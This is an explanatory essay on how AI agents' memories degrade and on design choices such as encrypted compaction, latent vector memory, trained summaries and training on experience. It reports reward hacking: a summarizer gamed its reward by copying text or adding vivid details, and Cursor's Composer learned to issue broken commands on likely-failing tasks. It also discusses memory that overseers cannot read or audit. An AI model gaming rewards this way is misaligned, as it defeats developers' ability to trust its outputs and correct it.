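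They also built a test called ARC-AGI Stream from puzzles with colored grids. Each puzzle gives examples of a grid before and after some change, and the model must write a program that makes the same change to new grids. The puzzles fall into six families based on which objects change, such as the largest object or those inside a frame. There are seven possible changes, such as recoloring or mirroring. Because the researchers knew each puzzle's family, they could see when a model mixed up unrelated lessons.

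In some tests, lessons helped at first and then became less useful. On the science tasks, GPT-5.4-mini's score peaked after about 20 updates and then declined until the test ended at 100, sometimes falling below its score without memory. On the shopping tasks, the success rate was 64 percent with lessons from eight past attempts but 20 percent with lessons from 128, the same as without memory.

The pattern also appeared when a coding agent was free to inspect, revise and delete its own notes. The table shows the percentage of 50 grid puzzles the agent solved with each of four models.

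| | No memory | Best score with memory | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78 | 80 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40 | 58 | 48 |
| GLM 5.2 | 22 | 44 | 22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28 | 40 | 18 |

These drops are probably somewhat exaggerated, because the best of several scores is usually partly due to luck. Even at the end, Claude Sonnet 5 did better with its notes than without them.

In ten repeated runs with GPT-5.4, updating the lessons after every puzzle reduced accuracy from 51.8 percent after 100 steps to 43.2 percent after 400. When each update covered 32 puzzles, accuracy instead rose from 56.2 to 59.0 percent over the same period. Both final scores were above the 38.6 percent that GPT-5.4 achieved without memory. Larger batches let the model see more examples of each family before it writes a lesson, which makes it easier to tell the families apart.

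Adding about 790,000 tokens of irrelevant puzzles lowered accuracy by less than 4 points, so the length of the memory was not the main problem. Each of seven memory systems declined from its peak in at least one setting, so the cause is not a flaw in one product.

### Nineteen solved puzzles

Zhang and colleagues took 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory, gave them to it again with the correct solutions, and had it update its lessons after each one. After ten rounds, it solved only 10 of the 19. When it instead wrote its lessons from all 19 puzzles in one update, it still solved at least 18.

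The paper's abstract instead gives GPT-5.4 a failure rate of 54 percent on the puzzles. In the main text and the figure, its accuracy is 53 to 54 percent, so it failed on about 46 or 47 percent. The abstract seems to have reported the success rate as the failure rate.

Repeating the experiment ten times gave a less dramatic result. Average accuracy was 55.8 percent when the lessons were updated after each puzzle and 70.0 percent when they were written once for the whole set, a difference of about 14 points.

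The starting point of 100 percent also makes the drop look larger than it was. Zhang and colleagues ran a further test on the 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 solved at least half the time without memory, and it averaged 58.5 percent. If the 33 include the original 19, as they should, GPT-5.4 can't have been solving all 19 every time, or the average would have been at least 79 percent. Its original perfect score was presumably partly luck.

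On the 33 puzzles, accuracy was 55.1 percent after one round of updates and 38.5 percent after ten. This drop is a better estimate of the harm than the drop from 100 to 53, and it is still large. The model's notes made it worse at puzzles whose solutions it had already seen. After ten rounds, it also failed 13 puzzles in all ten runs.

An automatic method for improving prompts recovered part of the loss, raising accuracy with the damaged notes from 47.9 to 66.3 percent. The prompt it found told GPT-5.4 to treat any stored strategy as a tentative hint and ignore it if the examples suggested otherwise.

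### Which part of an update does the damage

When a model updates its memory, it may lose information as it first turns an example into a lesson, its earlier lessons may bias the new one, or it may damage an old lesson by rewriting it. Zhang and colleagues tried to separate these errors by limiting what GPT-5.4 could see or change. The table shows its accuracy after 400 updates, each based on one puzzle.

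| What the model could do | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrite old lessons in place | 43.2% |
| Add lessons, with the old ones visible | 50.0% |
| Add and delete lessons, but not rewrite them | 64.0% |
| Add lessons, with the old ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Keep the raw logs and write no lessons | 76.6% |

The raw logs, which here contained the puzzles and the code that solved them, gave the best results, and in-place rewriting gave the worst. Zhang and colleagues conclude that rewriting is the most damaging part of an update, but the table supports this only weakly. Banning rewriting raised accuracy by 6.8 points, about as much as the rewriting result typically varied between runs. Hiding the old lessons added another 20 points, so with one puzzle per update, the influence of old lessons on new ones may do more harm than rewriting does.

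Hiding the old lessons isn't a practical solution, though. In a test with eight puzzles per update, a model that could not see its earlier lessons accumulated nearly five times as many entries, until they no longer fitted in the context window. Its accuracy was also slightly lower than when the lessons were shown. Seeing earlier lessons can help a model decide where new material belongs, and with fewer updates, an old mistake has fewer chances to spread.

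It is also unclear how much the model lost when it first wrote a lesson. The best method for writing lessons scored 6.6 points below logs with code, but logs in ordinary language scored 70.4 percent, almost the same as the lessons. Much of the gap may therefore come from the missing code.

Letting the model delete lessons without rewriting the others raised accuracy from 50.0 to 64.0 percent with one puzzle per update, and from 56.0 to 66.0 percent with eight. A deleted lesson can no longer mislead the agent, and the remaining lessons keep their exact wording. In the shopping test, results improved when one procedure was removed, because that procedure had led the agent to keep clicking through pages of products instead of buying one. For the museum agent, deleting an outdated note about draft labels would be safer than merging it with a note about photographs.

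Deletion can still remove something important, and these puzzles probably understate that risk. Each family of puzzles came up many times, so the model could write a deleted lesson again. But Ruth may mention an exception only once, and an agent that deletes it may not get another chance to record it.

Raw logs also did well on other tasks. Over four repeats of the household chores, GPT-5.4-mini succeeded 91.1 percent of the time with all its past logs in the context window, compared with 57.1 to 75.3 percent for three methods that wrote lessons from logs, and 51.6 percent without memory. But agents can't keep every log in the context window forever, and Zhang and colleagues accept that long-running agents will eventually need some form of summary.

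### Three ways a lesson goes wrong

Zhang and colleagues read the stored lessons and found that the model had often gone wrong by grouping examples that did not belong together. GPT-5.4 could tell the six families of puzzles apart if it had time, but its collection of raw examples took 71 steps, with eight puzzles in each, to cover all six. When it had to write lessons at every step, it often merged different families.

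In one run, 19 puzzles from all six families ended up as a single lesson. The lesson was to find a frame, erase everything outside it and hollow out the objects inside. GPT-5.4 then faced a puzzle that only required erasing everything of one color. It followed the lesson, produced an empty grid and failed all ten tests. Without the lesson, it passed all ten.

Other lessons lost the conditions that limited when they applied. GPT-5-mini repeatedly rewrote its notes on a puzzle about recoloring the largest object. The first version included "max size", but by the 50th this had become a "derived per-object numeric attribute", which doesn't specify what to measure. Lessons this vague can also interfere with other tasks. When an agent combined its lessons from 15 kinds of science task, it accumulated about five times as many overgeneral entries as when it wrote lessons for each task separately.

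A lesson can also be too narrow. When the model repeatedly saw only one family of puzzles, its lessons came to fit those examples. It could still solve exact repeats, but its accuracy fell sharply on simple variations.

These failures only partly match the mathematics of retelling. The vague lesson about an "attribute" may have moved toward the general advice a language model would write anyway. In another lesson, the instructions for finding the objects inside a frame survived many rewrites almost word for word, but the final step changed from mirroring the objects to recoloring them, and then to moving them. The new steps probably came from more recent puzzles, whereas the retelling model assumes that every writer has the same fixed expectation and receives no new evidence.

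### Forgetting caused by training

Neural networks can lose old skills when developers train them on new tasks, because the training changes weights that the old tasks depended on. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Zhang and colleagues argue that their agents had a different problem, and that the agents' unchanged weights are only one reason it was different.

GPT-5.4 got worse while working on the same puzzles repeatedly, whereas catastrophic forgetting usually follows a change of task. Mixing families of puzzles in one update made the lessons worse, although mixing old and new tasks normally reduces catastrophic forgetting. The same examples also did more harm when they arrived one at a time than together.

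The stores filled up with claims that had never been true, which also suggests that the problem was not catastrophic forgetting, where old knowledge fades. In one run, GPT-5.4 saw its failed attempts as well as its successes. It mistook a recurring piece of faulty code for a clue and wrote a detailed rule about shifting the strokes of letter-like shapes, although no puzzle followed such a rule.

Developers can reduce catastrophic forgetting by including old examples in later training, but for a damaged store, Zhang and colleagues recommend keeping the original episodes and recording lessons less often.

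### Facts that lasted ten nights

Zou found that recall did not decline with the age of a fact over ten nights, which seems to be evidence against errors building up. If every nightly update damaged the store, the oldest facts should have been recalled worst.

However, a memory can be old without having been rewritten many times. Zou instructed the model to update an entry when something had changed or come up again, and any entry the model did not mention stayed unchanged. A fact from the first day could have lasted all ten nights without being rewritten. There were also at most ten rounds of updates in ten nights, compared with 400 in the puzzle tests.

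A modest decline would also have been hard to see. If the model had rewritten every fact every night and lost 2 percent of them each time, 82 percent would have remained after ten nights. Zou had only about 25 questions for each age, if they were evenly spread, and the scores varied enough between ages to hide a loss of that size.

The kind of content probably matters too. Most of Zou's questions asked for facts about a user, which a model can copy without deciding how widely they apply. For example, "the harbor photographs are in box 12" can stay unchanged through many edits. A lesson has to state when it applies, and each new example gives the model a reason to broaden or narrow it. The model might revise "check for copies before deleting photographs" whenever Ruth deletes something else.

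Facts are not always safer. Zou's size limit was generous, and a tighter one might have removed exact numbers. *Facts as First Class Objects* argues that summaries tend to lose such numbers early.

*Remember Before You're Asked* (2026) describes a test with more rounds, in which its system, MemDream, reorganized memories of nine long conversations up to 20 times. Retention of rare facts and answer quality fell by 12 to 13 percent, or about 0.7 percent per round if the loss was steady. Invented content did not build up, since the error rate in entries the model had written was 26.6 percent at the start and 24.7 percent at the end. The system normally runs only two or three rounds, and its performance was stable over that many.

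Repeated updating can seriously damage lessons and seems to damage facts less, but no experiment described here compared the two directly. A fair test would put facts and lessons in the same store, use the version history to count how often the model rewrote each entry, and measure how accuracy changes with that count rather than with the entry's age.

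## Design choices that make agent memory more or less like human memory

The researchers who studied damaged lessons could see "max size" turn into a vague phrase because their agents stored memory as plain text. Developers can store memory in other ways, and some agents now have memories that nobody can read, or that nobody can remove without changing the model. In these respects, these agents are more like people than the museum agent is.

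### Encrypted summaries

When a conversation outgrows a limit set by the developer, OpenAI's service can automatically compact it into an encrypted block that OpenAI calls "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable". The developer's program sends the block back with the next request, and the model continues from it. OpenAI's reference page for developers who trigger compaction themselves, *Compact conversation*, lists more than 100 model names, including GPT-6.2 Astra, so compaction is an ordinary feature of current products.

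When a developer triggers compaction, the output keeps all the user's messages and adds one encrypted block. The block replaces the model's messages, reasoning, tool calls, and tool results, according to earlier documentation quoted in *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum.

In the museum agent's August job, Ruth's request would therefore survive word for word. But the block would replace the nephew's letter, because the agent found it with a tool, and the remark about the missing newspaper, because the model wrote it. Ruth could not check whether the block still held the condition. She could ask the agent what it knew about the copyright, but she would have to rely on its answer, as she would with a person. With automatic compaction, the developer's program may also drop everything before the latest block, including her request.

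This only partly restores the third premise, that a changed memory goes unnoticed because no earlier version survives. Nobody can see what the summary left out, but the original conversation survives if the developer saves it. The UK AI Security Institute's compaction tool saves it and shortens only what the model sees. By default, the tool uses a provider's own compaction where one exists, which the institute describes as producing a "provider-specific representation". Such a representation can be readable, since the institute puts Anthropic's service in the same category as OpenAI's, and Anthropic's model writes its summaries in ordinary language.

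OpenAI recommends compaction to balance quality, cost and speed. The encrypted block also suits customers who don't want OpenAI to retain their data, because their own program can store the block between requests.

### Memory stored as numbers

Many text stores already use numbers for searching. They give each entry an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and find the entries whose embeddings are closest to the question's. People can still read those entries, but in a latent memory the model works from the numbers themselves, which may be stored without any text.

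*Memorilla* (2026) describes one such system, in which an encoder converts each document into vectors once, when the document arrives. For each question, a trained module reads the stored vectors and produces a few "soft tokens", vectors that a language model processes alongside the question. In tests on text games where an agent explores rooms and uses objects, the agent won 37.5 percent of new games in at least one of three attempts, compared with 25 percent when it had its full history as text.

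*ElasticMem* (2026) gives the usual reason for such designs, which is that text memories are easy to interpret but use up the context window. *The Latent Space* (2026), a survey, adds that text loses the layout of a screen or a room. However, *Neural Cheat Sheets* (2026), an article by Applied Compute, which builds agents for businesses, reports that a model's saved internal states often give the best performance but take up several orders of magnitude more storage than text summaries. These states also work only with the model that produced them, so Ruth could not give such a memory to a different model to see whether the agent's caution transferred with it.

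Latent memory is still mostly at the research stage. It restores the same part of the third premise as encryption does, but it doesn't restore the first premise by itself, since answering a question leaves Memorilla's stored vectors unchanged. Latent memory also doesn't have to be unreadable. *NextMem* (2026) aims to produce vectors that a model can turn back into the original text.

Storing memories by meaning can also bring back a human error that text stores avoid. In *The Price of Meaning*, Barman, Starenky and colleagues (2026) tested whether several kinds of memory would falsely recognize the word missing from each of 24 classic lists of related words, such as *sleep* for a list containing *bed*, *rest* and *tired*. Their vector store accepted a word if its embedding was close enough to the list's average. With the threshold set so that the store rejected all unrelated words, it accepted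 14 of the 24 missing words. A network that linked similar entries accepted five. Keyword search over files and a language model with the list in its context window accepted none.

The error follows from how such a store accepts or rejects words. Suppose it scores each word by a weighted sum of the numbers in the word's embedding, and accepts any word whose score passes a threshold. If *bed*, *rest* and *tired* score 0.80, 0.86 and 0.92, and the embedding of *sleep* is exactly the average of theirs, then *sleep* scores 0.86. Any threshold low enough to accept *bed* will also accept *sleep*. Barman and colleagues prove that the store also accepts a missing word that is only near such an average, provided the gap is smaller than the margin by which the listed words pass. They report that all 24 missing words met this condition. The store still rejected ten of them, presumably because its threshold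 was strict enough to reject some listed words as well.

*The Geometry of Forgetting* (2026), an earlier paper by the same team, treats the store's rate of 58 percent as a close match to a human rate of about 55 percent. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the 55 percent is how often Roediger and McDermott's students wrote down the missing word from memory. The store's task was closer to their recognition test, where people falsely recognized the missing word much more often.

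The vector store also forgot older entries, becoming worse at finding them as similar ones accumulated, although it had deleted nothing. Barman and colleagues had designed part of this decline by lowering the scores of older entries and adding noise that grew with age. But recall hardly declined when there were no similar entries, so competition between entries mattered too. Keyword search did not forget, but it agreed with search by meaning on only 15.5 percent of queries. The team declares a financial interest in the company Dynamis Labs.

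These errors should matter less when the search returns text, because the model can read the list and see that *sleep* isn't on it.

### Summaries trained for a model to read

Developers who train a model to write useful summaries may get text that people struggle to follow. Applied Compute trained a small Qwen model to summarize stories, research papers and patient records in as little as a twentieth of their length. A second model with fixed weights then answered multiple-choice questions using only the summary, and the first model was rewarded when those answers were correct.

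The first versions of the reward produced useless summaries. When the reward measured how predictable the summary made the original document, the model sometimes copied out the document's opening. When it measured the probability of the correct answer, the model added vivid details that made the reader more confident about questions it already got right. The final reward for each question is

change in correctness + 0.1 × change in margin

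where correctness is 1 or 0, and the margin is the logarithm of the correct answer's probability divided by that of the likeliest wrong answer. The change in margin can count for at most 1 in either direction. Suppose a summary raises the correct answer from 30 to 50 percent and lowers the likeliest wrong one from 40 to 25 percent. The answer is now right and the margin has risen by 0.98, so the reward is about 1.1. If the reader had already answered correctly, extra confidence could earn at most 0.1.

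With this reward, the model sometimes wrote in dense shorthand. One patient's entry includes "Treatment: captopril, carvedilol, aspirin; no vincristine". Vincristine is a chemotherapy drug, and it is unclear from the entry whether the patient must avoid it, stopped taking it or never received it. A doctor could follow most of the note. Applied Compute argues that its summaries remain auditable, which is a selling point for its memory product, but readers may be unable to tell what a summary leaves out even if they understand every word.

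Training doesn't always have this effect. In CompactionRL, the method for training coding agents described earlier, Li and colleagues found that summaries became longer and more detailed when training rewarded them. Applied Compute penalized length, which probably explains much of the difference.

Trained summaries are already in use. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (Sandlund, 2026) lists OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and Cursor's Composer as models that their developers trained to compact their context, although untrained summaries remain the default in popular coding tools. Developers train summaries because agents then finish more tasks while reading less text. Training strengthens the second premise, that changes follow the rememberer's present aims, because it rewards whatever serves the task. If the shorthand becomes hard enough to read, errors will also go unnoticed, as in the third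 premise.

### Experience trained into the weights

The biggest step toward human memory is to train the model on its own experience. Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Sleep-Time Training*, do this while the user is away:

1. A helper model, GPT-5.6-Luna, turns the agent's flawed attempts at the day's tasks into corrected ones. The system runs these to check that they work, and the agent's model trains on those that pass.
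2. The agent tries the tasks again. The helper finds the earliest mistake in each attempt and replaces only that action, and the agent carries on from there. If the result still has a mistake, the process repeats.
3. Reinforcement learning makes the behavior in successful attempts more likely, whether or not the helper repaired them.

Each night's training uses only that day's work, so the agent carries earlier days forward only in its weights.

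Liu and colleagues tested this on simulated tasks for one invented user with fixed preferences, such as for formatting. The score was the product of task completion, efficiency and respect for the user's preferences. After three days of training, a model with 4 billion parameters scored 40.8 out of 100 when the request included one preference, compared with 21.8 for the best alternative. It scored 39.3 with no hint of the preferences.

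Liu and colleagues take this small drop as a sign that the weights now hold the preferences, but the evidence is weak. ReasoningBank, which stores lessons as text, scored 23.5 without the hints, up from 20.9 with them, so removing them may not have made the tasks much harder. The trained model also did better overall, which would raise its score even if it had learned little about the user. A separate score for preferences would be a better test.

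This method is still experimental. For the smallest model, one user's training took about 12 GPU-hours a day, or an hour and a half on eight expensive GPUs. In return, the agent has no notes to search or extra text to read while the user waits. *Language Models Need Sleep* (2026) likewise argues that models should alternate between use and consolidation instead of being trained once and then staying fixed.

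Cursor already trains its commercial model, Composer, on how people use it, though not separately for each person. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe collecting billions of tokens from users' sessions, converting users' responses into rewards and updating the model's weights. The company tests new versions for regressions and can release one as often as every five hours. In one comparison, users sent 3.1 percent fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. But Composer also learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because the system discarded those attempts instead of penalizing them. It also learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions. The developers found both problems and changed the rewards.

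Once an agent is trained on its experience, its memory is no longer separate from the model. Ruth could delete the museum agent's notes and see whether its caution disappeared, but she couldn't delete what an agent learned in one afternoon from its weights. A developer can save the weights each night, but restoring Monday's weights also removes everything useful the agent learned afterward, and comparing them with later weights doesn't show what the agent learned.

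The fourth premise, that later conduct draws on the changed memory, becomes much more likely to hold, because an agent can ignore a note but not its weights, which affect everything it does. The first premise also becomes roughly true, since using the agent produces the material that changes its weights.

A model may also mix up similar memories stored in its weights. Barman and colleagues asked a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model over 14,000 factual questions. It correctly answered all the questions with fewer than 50 closely related Wikipedia entries, but only 11 percent of those with more than 1,000. The two groups of questions may have differed in other ways, such as how well known their subjects were.

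### Two agents with opposite designs

Suppose two museums build agents on the same model. The first museum's agent, which I'll call the reviewed agent, keeps the raw log of every session and writes dated entries. The system saves every version, and a summary replaces the original only after a person has compared the two. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which a background process proposes changes to memory before committing them.

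The second museum's agent, the nightly agent, keeps a single copy of its memory as vectors. Every night it rewrites that copy and trains its weights on the result. It doesn't save the old copy or the old weights. Each part of this design exists, but none of the systems described here combines them all.

| Premise | Reviewed agent | Nightly agent |
|---|---|---|
| Using a memory opens it to change | No, unless a person approves an edit | Yes, at the next nightly update |
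| Changes follow present beliefs and aims | In proposed summaries, which a person can reject | Yes, with no outside check |
| Changes go unnoticed because no earlier version survives | No | Yes |
| Later conduct draws on the changed memory | Depends on the entry | Yes, even if someone deletes the vectors |

The premises lead to different predictions about which human findings should apply.

| Human finding | Reviewed agent | Nightly agent |
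|---|---|---|
| Recall can change a memory | Should not apply | Facts that come up during the day should change more overnight than others |
| Misleading information changes later reports | Applies until the agent checks the log | Should last after the misleading text is gone |
| People recognize related words they never saw | Should not apply while the list is available | Should apply |
| Memories fade, especially among similar ones | The text should last, though a search may miss it | Should apply |
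| False records of opinions shift later views | Only while the false record remains | Part of the shift should last |
| People with amnesia still know their own traits | Learned preferences should disappear with the store | Many should survive deletion of the vectors |

Each prediction could be disproved. For the first finding, a researcher could teach the nightly agent 40 facts about the museum, bring up 20 of them the next day and test all 40 the following morning. If the two halves changed equally, nightly rewriting would be altering memories whether or not the agent used them, unlike in reconsolidation. Any unapproved change to an entry would disprove the prediction about the reviewed agent.

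In the test with misleading information, the prediction for the nightly agent is wrong if the agent gives the original answer as soon as the false text is gone. The prediction for the reviewed agent is wrong if that agent keeps repeating the false detail even when it can read the correct log. In the test with related words, the nightly agent should accept *sleep* more often than an unrelated word that was also missing from the list. The prediction is wrong if it doesn't, or if the reviewed agent accepts *sleep* while reading the list.

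If facts fade, the nightly agent should recall older ones less well, with the largest losses among facts that resemble many others. If it recalls facts equally well regardless of their age and of how many similar facts it has learned, the finding does not apply to it. The first evidence is unclear. After the last night of training, the two smaller models that Liu and colleagues tested did slightly worse on the first day's tasks than on the third day's, but the largest did about equally well on both.

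The last two findings depend most directly on whether memory is separate from the model. A researcher could run the false-opinion test proposed earlier for the museum agent on both agents, letting a night pass before removing the false text. Only the reviewed agent should then return fully to its first answer. Deleting all stored memories would test the amnesia finding. The nightly agent should still follow a preference it learned at the museum, while the reviewed agent should go back to the original model's behavior.

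Zou, whose agent rewrote a text memory for ten nights, plans an experiment close to some of these tests, which would train a small open model each night on clean or corrupted transcripts. The nightly agent may still resist some errors better than a person would, because a few nights of museum work may do little to change the vast knowledge it gained in its original training. The predictions are therefore more likely to hold for personal details and local rules, which the model could not have known before.

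### A readable store that nobody checks

Suppose a third museum has a readable store with a full version history, but the agent edits its notes without approval and nobody reads them. Changes then go unnoticed, as they do in human memory, even though earlier versions survive.

Until someone looks at the saved versions, this agent should behave exactly like one with no version history, because the model reads only the current text. The prediction would be wrong if the two agents made different numbers of errors in the same circumstances. It doesn't apply to agents that can read their own history, as Letta's can, because they might notice a lost condition themselves.

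Zou's agent stored wrong details as fact. Anyone could have read them, but no one corrected them during the run. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* calls a visible audit trail the key safety mechanism, but the trail doesn't change the agent's behavior unless someone reads it.

How much a version history helps therefore depends on how often someone checks the note against it. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the agent rewrites the note every night, and each rewrite has a 5 percent chance of dropping a condition and never restores one. If each check finds and repairs any loss, the condition would be missing on about 14 percent of days with a check every five nights, and about 39 percent with a check every 20 nights. If nobody checked, the condition would eventually be dropped and stay missing, even though the history still contained it.
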